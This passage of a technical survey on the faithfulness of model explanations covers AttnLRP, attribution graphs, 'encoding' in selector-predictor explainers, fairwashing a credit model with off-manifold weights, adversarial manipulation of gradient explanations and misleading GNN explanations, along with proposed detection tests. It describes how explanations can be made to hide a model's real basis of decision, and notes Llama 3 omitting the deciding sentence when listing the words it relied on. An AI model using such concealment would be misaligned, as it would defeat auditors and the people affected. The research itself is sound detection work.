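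They also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "barry" and "lee" pushed the output towards a positive review, while "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards a negative one. But because the method treats attention as fixed, it measures only the effect of the information a name passes on. If a name lowered the score by drawing attention away from "best", the method would miss this effect.

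### Passing credit through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that freezing attention makes explanations less faithful because queries and keys get no credit. Their method, also called AttnLRP, keeps normalisation frozen but passes credit back through attention in three steps.

The first step divides the credit for each product of a proportion and a value equally between the two. This is the Shapley value's answer to the pay example in Section 5. The second step passes the proportions' credit through the softmax to the scores. If R(ai) is the credit of a proportion and R(a) is the sum of these credits, the credit of the score is

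R(zi) = zi·(R(ai) − ai·R(a))

The third step divides each score's credit equally between the query and the key.

In the first case of the two-token example, A's product is 3.6, so 1.8 goes to A's value and 1.8 to its proportion. B's product is zero, so its value and proportion get nothing. The softmax step then gives B's score 1·(0 − 0.1·1.8) = −0.18, and half of this, −0.09, goes to B's key. The same calculation for the second case gives −0.8:

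| | B's score is 1 | B's score is 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.6 | 2 |
| Change in output due to B's presence | −0.4 | −2 |
| B's contribution, attention frozen | 0 | 0 |
| B's contribution, AttnLRP | −0.09 | −0.8 |

AttnLRP is a clear improvement because it gives B a negative contribution that grows when B receives more attention, although it understates the effect. But the contributions no longer add up to the outputs. Across the values, keys and query, they total 2.2 in the first case and 1 in the second, both well short. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because the softmax still gives every token an equal weight when all the scores are zero. They regard part of its output as a constant, like a bias, that belongs to no token.

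Shifting every score by the same amount also changes the credit the rule assigns, even though the proportions stay the same. For example, lowering scores of 3.2 and 1 to 2.2 and 0 leaves B's key with no credit, because the rule multiplies by its score of 0.

Achtibat and colleagues compared their method with the frozen version. The first three rows of this table give the gap, in deletion tests, between removing the least important features first and removing the most important first. The last two rows give the share of questions for which the highest-ranked token was part of the correct answer.

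| Model and task | Attention frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answering questions | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, answering questions | 91% | 94% |

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the largest gap, which is for Mixtral, to parts of the model other than attention. Mixtral uses another softmax to choose among alternative subnetworks, called experts, and it also has gated layers. AttnLRP handles these parts differently too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of attention alone. The two methods are close for Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers. They are also close for the vision transformer, where Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax if speed matters. The two question-answering rows measure plausibility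 (Section 6).

### Tests that point in opposite directions

You et al. reached the opposite result with BERT. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the output, and correlated these changes with the contributions each method assigned to the tokens. On SST-2's short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 with attention frozen and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

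This is surprising, because the measured changes include the masked token's effect on attention, which frozen contributions leave out. You et al. blame the softmax rule. When all scores are equal, the rule can spread credit evenly over tokens that have no real influence. It also relies on the gradient, which can be a poor guide to a change as large as removing a token (Section 6). Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones. The result is good evidence that a poor estimate of attention's effect can be worse than no estimate, but it doesn't show that the effect is small.

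Their other test removed tokens one after another in order of importance. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST-2 (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). When You and colleagues ranked the tokens by the measured effect of masking each one alone, the scores were only 0.78 and 3.14. The effect of removing one token is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing many, and matching the effects of removing single tokens is only one aspect of faithfulness.

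You and colleagues also found that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets half the credit, and the contributions are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three factors to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks. They found the same dependence in a small trained network that used attention without a softmax. Multiplying its matrices in a different order didn't affect the output, but the two sets of contributions had a correlation of only 0.79. Crediting the weight computation brings back the problem of Section 5, that the contributions depend on how one writes the formula.

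Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested explanation methods on subject-verb agreement. A verb must agree with its subject, so an explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should point to the subject. On about 29,000 samples, they measured how often the subject was among the two tokens with the largest contributions. They included a third method, ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention as fixed but doesn't trace credit back through the layers between the attention steps.

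| Model | LRP, attention frozen | ALTI-Logit, attention frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | – | 77.5% |
| BERT large | 56.0% | – | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 61.4% | 88.5% |

AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama, but both frozen methods beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar parts. Two of the researchers helped develop AttnLRP, which makes its loss on GPT-2 more credible. Their test has the usual weakness of tests with known answers (Section 6).

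The results seem to depend as much on the test as on the model. On BERT, passing credit through the softmax was better than treating attention as fixed at finding the subject of a verb, but worse at predicting the effect of masking a word. On Llama models, which are closest in design to current systems, both comparisons favour AttnLRP. Since the methods also differ in other layers, the Llama results are only moderate evidence that frozen attention omits something important in these models.

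However, a 2020 result cited by You and colleagues shows that transformers can still perform surprisingly well when fixed patterns that ignore the input replace the learned attention. Where that holds, freezing attention loses little, because the attention proportions hardly need to depend on the text.

Freezing is also used outside attention. Arras and colleagues report that a 2024 extension of LRP to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, uses the same strategy of treating selected factors as constants and then multiplying gradients by inputs. They suggest extending their grammar test to such models, which would show whether the results depend on attention itself or on freezing in general.

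### Tracing why the model attends to a token

*Attribution graphs*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025 to trace how a language model produces a particular output, also rely on freezing. Their nodes include the tokens, the possible outputs and *features*, which are internal signals that ideally each stand for one recognisable concept. The researchers obtain the features by training replacement components that imitate some of the model's layers. They also freeze the attention proportions and the normalisation divisors. For a given text, each feature's direct effects on other features are then linear. A feature's activity is the sum of the effects it receives, once that sum passes a threshold.

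Such a graph includes intermediate steps that a list of contributions leaves out. But it takes the attention proportions as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. In the two-token example, the connection from A to the output would weaken from 3.6 to 2, but nothing in the graph would link this change to B.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap. They explain attention patterns by how features interact and add this information to the graphs. The approach is possible because a score is the product of a query and a key. If the signals behind the query and the key are each a sum of features, multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of features, with one member from each position:

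score = (q1 + q2)·(k1 + k2) = q1k1 + q1k2 + q2k1 + q2k2

If B's score rises from 1 to 3.2, the terms show which pair of features caused the rise. For example, the query might contain a feature for "looking for a place name", and B's key might have gained a feature for "is a place name". This kind of explanation covers part of how the weights are computed.

It is also harder to read than a list of contributions. Ten features at each position give 100 pairs, and an attention step has a score for every combination of a query and a key. A score also doesn't determine on its own how much attention a position gets, because the softmax compares it with the other scores. In the example, A's score is 3.2 in both cases, but A gets 90% of the attention in one and 50% in the other.

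## Exact contributions that hide the basis of a decision

The omissions described so far are side effects of designs meant to be transparent. Someone could also exploit them to conceal what a model relies on, such as a lender who uses a protected characteristic. Training can produce the same concealment without anyone intending it, because it usually rewards accurate predictions and not informative explanations.

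### One pixel that gives away the digit

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A *selector* takes the whole input and selects a few features. A *predictor* predicts the label from those features alone. If the predictor does well, the selected features appear to be the ones that matter.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested L2X, a method of this kind, on MNIST, allowing it to select only one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, far more than the value of one pixel could allow. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

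Jethani and colleagues call this *encoding* the prediction in the explanation. They also proved that training can favour it. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the method for each feature it shows, then the best solution never shows more than one feature.

EVAL-X, a test for encoding, trains a new predictor on randomly chosen subsets of the features. A random choice contains no information about the label, so this predictor can learn only from the features' values. Given only the single pixel L2X selected from each image, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing. In a task to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, accuracy with L2X's selections was 75.0% with L2X's own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. About half the images showed the condition, so guessing would give about 50%.

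The same methods also tend to leave out features that only determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means that images of the heart will help predict survival. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the right image, then leave the value out of the explanation. On three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor separately on random subsets of the features, included it every time.

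### Defining and detecting encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the idea formally. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it chose helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows those features' values. For example, a method might show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when it is not. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who sees height in the explanation can infer the diagnosis.

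They also give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should expect the label 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). But showing a instead of b reveals that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

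Two existing tests, ROAR and FRESH, remove the chosen features and check how well the remaining ones predict the label. In this example the remaining ones predict nothing, so both tests give the explanation a perfect score. EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that the correct label receives from the shown values alone, so scores closer to zero are better. Puli and colleagues propose a stricter test, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from this score. The penalty is the amount of information that the choice adds about the label once the values are known, multiplied by a factor that they set to 20. For the coin flips, the scores work out as follows:

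| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| c, together with whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always c alone | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| a or b alone, depending on c | −0.44 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to an explanation that doesn't encode. But if the explanation can show only one feature, EVAL-X scores the encoding one in the last row higher than the non-encoding one above it. STRIPE-X reverses this order, and Puli and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty does so for any such pair.

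The difference matters in practice because people want short explanations. In one experiment, each image contained two animals, and a colour determined which animal set the label. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X, the remedy proposed in 2021, to showing one of four patches. In every case, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and left out the colour.

They found the same pattern in explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They gave the model short texts with one adjective about the writer's day and one about a film, followed by a sentence that could tell the reader to swap the two. They then asked it for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

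### From chosen features to computed weights

These results concern methods that show some features and hide others, whereas a list of contributions covers every feature. Jethani and colleagues connect the two at the end of their paper, where they point out that a network that generates a linear model's parameters for each input could encode its prediction in those parameters. The mesomorphic networks of Section 2 generate parameters this way.

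In one respect, encoding is easier with weights than with selected features. A selector needs a predictor that learns to decode its selections, whereas multiplying a weight of f(x)/x1 by the first feature, x1, gives the output directly. A penalty that favours small coefficients may encourage such solutions. Suppose the features are 1 and 3, the output should be 6, and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The weights (6, 0) have a penalty of 6 and the weights (0, 2) have a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours crediting the larger feature, whether or not it determined the output. However, trained networks need not reach the solution with the smallest penalty. In Richman and Wüthrich's artificial test (Section 5), the coefficients of the two irrelevant features stayed close to zero.

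The formal definition is harder to apply to contributions. A full list of contributions always shows every feature, so the choice of features reveals nothing and the list cannot encode in Puli and colleagues' sense. Counting only features with non-zero contributions as "shown" does not solve the problem, because the explanation of the lender's first model in Section 4 always shows the complete form and never the missed payment. The value of the weight, 2 or −1, reveals the decision, but the definition doesn't consider weights. EVAL-X would still give this explanation a poor score, because a complete form doesn't predict who gets a loan. Checking whether the displayed values can account for the output therefore applies to contributions too, though the proofs cover only selected features.

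### Different weights, same outputs

A bank could also alter its model so that the contributions look harmless while every real applicant gets the same decision as before. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a linear credit model that relies mainly on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. It also receives income and tax, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The expression 0.4·income − tax is therefore zero for every applicant, and adding any multiple of it to the model changes no decision. For a woman with an income of 1 in the model's units, the contributions are:

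| Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Altered | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |
| Either model, after the correction described below | −0.9 | 0.086 | 0.014 | −0.8 |

Both models' contributions are exact. Gender's contribution is the same in both, but in the altered model it looks negligible next to those of income and tax. A careful reader could notice that income and tax nearly cancel each other out, but this would be much harder with hundreds of related features.

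This happens because every applicant's tax is 40% of their income, so all applicants lie on a plane within the three-dimensional space of possible inputs. Training and testing determine how the model behaves only on this plane. The slope at right angles to the plane can therefore take any value, and the gradient includes that slope. Similarly, images that look like digits or clothes probably occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values.

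Anders and colleagues proved that, for any classifier and almost any desired explanation, another classifier gives the same outputs on the data and an explanation close to the desired one. With suitably scaled values, the explanation's average squared error is at most d/D, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary and D is the number of features. For example, if MNIST's 784 pixels varied in only 15 independent directions, the bound would be about 0.02. The proof covers the gradient, Input × Gradient and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Requiring an exact sum would remove little of this freedom to choose the explanation, because exactness constrains the weights in only one direction (Section 5).

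The result held in experiments with networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The altered networks' explanations showed the number 42, whatever the image. Their similarity to the intended picture was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single altered network produced misleading explanations for the gradient, Input × Gradient and integrated gradients methods at once.

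These explanations could be called faithful, because the altered credit model's weights correctly show that its output would change sharply for an applicant whose tax was not 40% of their income. But no such applicant exists, and a correct description of the model's behaviour on impossible inputs can hide what a rejected applicant wants to know, which is what separates her from the people who got a loan.

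Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient at right angles to the data. In the credit example, this gives both models the same weights, and the last row of the table shows that gender dominates again. For images, one first has to estimate the surface on which the data lie. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they expect it to be difficult for ImageNet. The corrected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate, even for someone who knew about the correction.

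### Different explanations for nearly identical images

Manipulating an explanation doesn't always require access to the model. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network as it was and changed the image. Barely visible changes gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, including Input × Gradient, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The bull mastiff example in Section 3 showed that explanations can change abruptly, but here the researchers chose the new explanation.

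The cause is the curvature of the surface formed by all the inputs that give the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. At the kink in the small network of Section 1, the weights turn by 63 degrees, from (3, −1) to (1, 1). Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a smooth network, the direction of the gradient can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface.

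They therefore propose computing the explanation from a copy of the network with smooth curves in place of the ReLUs. This largely restored the original explanations and made new manipulations harder. It requires one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad, which has a similar effect, requires 10 to 50 of each.

However, the smoothed explanation is no longer exact. For the small network, the recommended amount of smoothing gives weights of about (1.99, −0.03) at (2.01, 1.99) and (1.97, −0.01) at (1.99, 2.01). The jump is gone, but the contributions at the first point add up to 3.95, while the output is 4.04. The weights also belong to a network that nobody uses for predictions, which is the loss of faithfulness that Tan and Tian described (Section 3).

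Later defences change the training instead. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) lists several, including one that trains networks to have similar gradients at neighbouring inputs. It also mentions a method that calculates an upper bound on how far a manipulation can change a gradient explanation.

### Accurate graph networks with uninformative explanations

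Misleading explanations can also come from models designed to explain themselves. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested graph networks that explain each prediction with a subgraph, a part of the graph. One of them, GISST, learns which links matter. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the graph with typical examples called prototypes.

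The test gives the network only the subgraph and measures how much its predicted probabilities change. An unfaithfulness of 0 means no change, and the maximum is 1. Christiansen and colleagues also ran the test on random subgraphs of the same size, which earlier evaluations had lacked. These are some of the results:

| Network and task | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness, own explanation | Unfaithfulness, random subgraph |
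|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, drugs that reach the brain | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GISST, drugs that reach the brain | 87% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| PIGNN+T, house or ring | 98% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PIGNN+P, house or ring | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PIGNN+P, combinations of shapes | 96% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In 5 of the 14 combinations of network and task with usable results, the random subgraph was at least as faithful as the network's own explanation. The results varied considerably between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype networks may be faithful when explained in terms of their prototypes, but lose this faithfulness when they translate the prototypes into nodes and links. The concept-based networks in Section 3 have a similar problem when they display a concept as a set of images.

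In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

A follow-up, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), describes a task in which a network must tell whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The network can count the red and blue nodes while it selects its explanation, then show the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. Its predictions are perfect, but its explanations consist only of nodes that are the same in every graph. This is the encoding that Jethani and colleagues found. Azzolin and colleagues proved that it can be an optimal solution for five designs, including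 GSAT, which Groß and colleagues compared with B-cos networks (Section 6).

Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs to give irrelevant explanations, such as background patches for digits or punctuation for film reviews. The training succeeded in nearly every case and hardly reduced accuracy. GSAT's accuracy on a task with molecules, for example, fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. Existing faithfulness tests often failed to detect these explanations. One such test replaces everything in the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. On the coloured graphs, it rejected at most 3% of the explanations.

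Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test that keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these additions changes the prediction. It rejected about half the misleading explanations on the coloured graphs and nearly all of them on the digits. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the network's prediction on a partial graph is unreliable, a risk they accept to catch more of the misleading ones.

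Uninformative explanations also appeared without anyone trying to produce them. With settings that favoured small explanations, SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly but highlighted background patches, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT, trained on the same digits, was 94.7% accurate, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On film reviews, GSAT passed completely because it returned the entire text as its explanation. A list that gives every feature some contribution would also pass, so the test doesn't check whether the sizes of the contributions are right.

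Having a simpler model handle part of the prediction can make such explanations more faithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds an interpretable channel alongside the graph network and reports considerable gains in faithfulness on a task where the network could use that channel.

### How much alignment and stability rule out

Defenders of B-cos networks can reply that these failures affect networks with unconstrained weights. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) acknowledges that an exact linear summary need not be interpretable and relies on alignment to make it interpretable. Alignment does rule out some manipulations. In the credit example, the cosine between the weights and the input of a man with an income of 1 is 0.75 for the original model and 0.0006 for the altered one. The added weights are at right angles to the data, so they lengthen the weight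 vector without raising the output. A B-cos unit with such weights would have an output close to zero.

But even with alignment, the weight computation can hide a feature's influence, as the cosine factor did in the B-cos unit of Section 2. Someone who controls training can also remove the incentives that produce alignment.

Stability protects against other manipulations. Weights that change slowly can't jump when someone alters an image slightly, which addresses Dombrowski and colleagues' result. However, Zheng and colleagues changed the concepts in a self-explaining network while its weights hardly moved. The penalty that pulls the weights towards the gradient would also detect a weight of f(x)/x1 in most cases. It would not detect the altered credit model, because that model's weights are the same for every input and so satisfy every stability condition in Section 3, including the strictest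 setting of LiD-GLM.

It is still uncertain how well either constraint works against deliberate concealment, because the experiments above did not involve B-cos networks. Anders et al. and Dombrowski et al. used conventional models, and the graph networks in the faithfulness tests return subgraphs instead of weighted sums. Jethani et al. note the risk of encoding in networks that generate the coefficients of a linear model, but they don't measure it.
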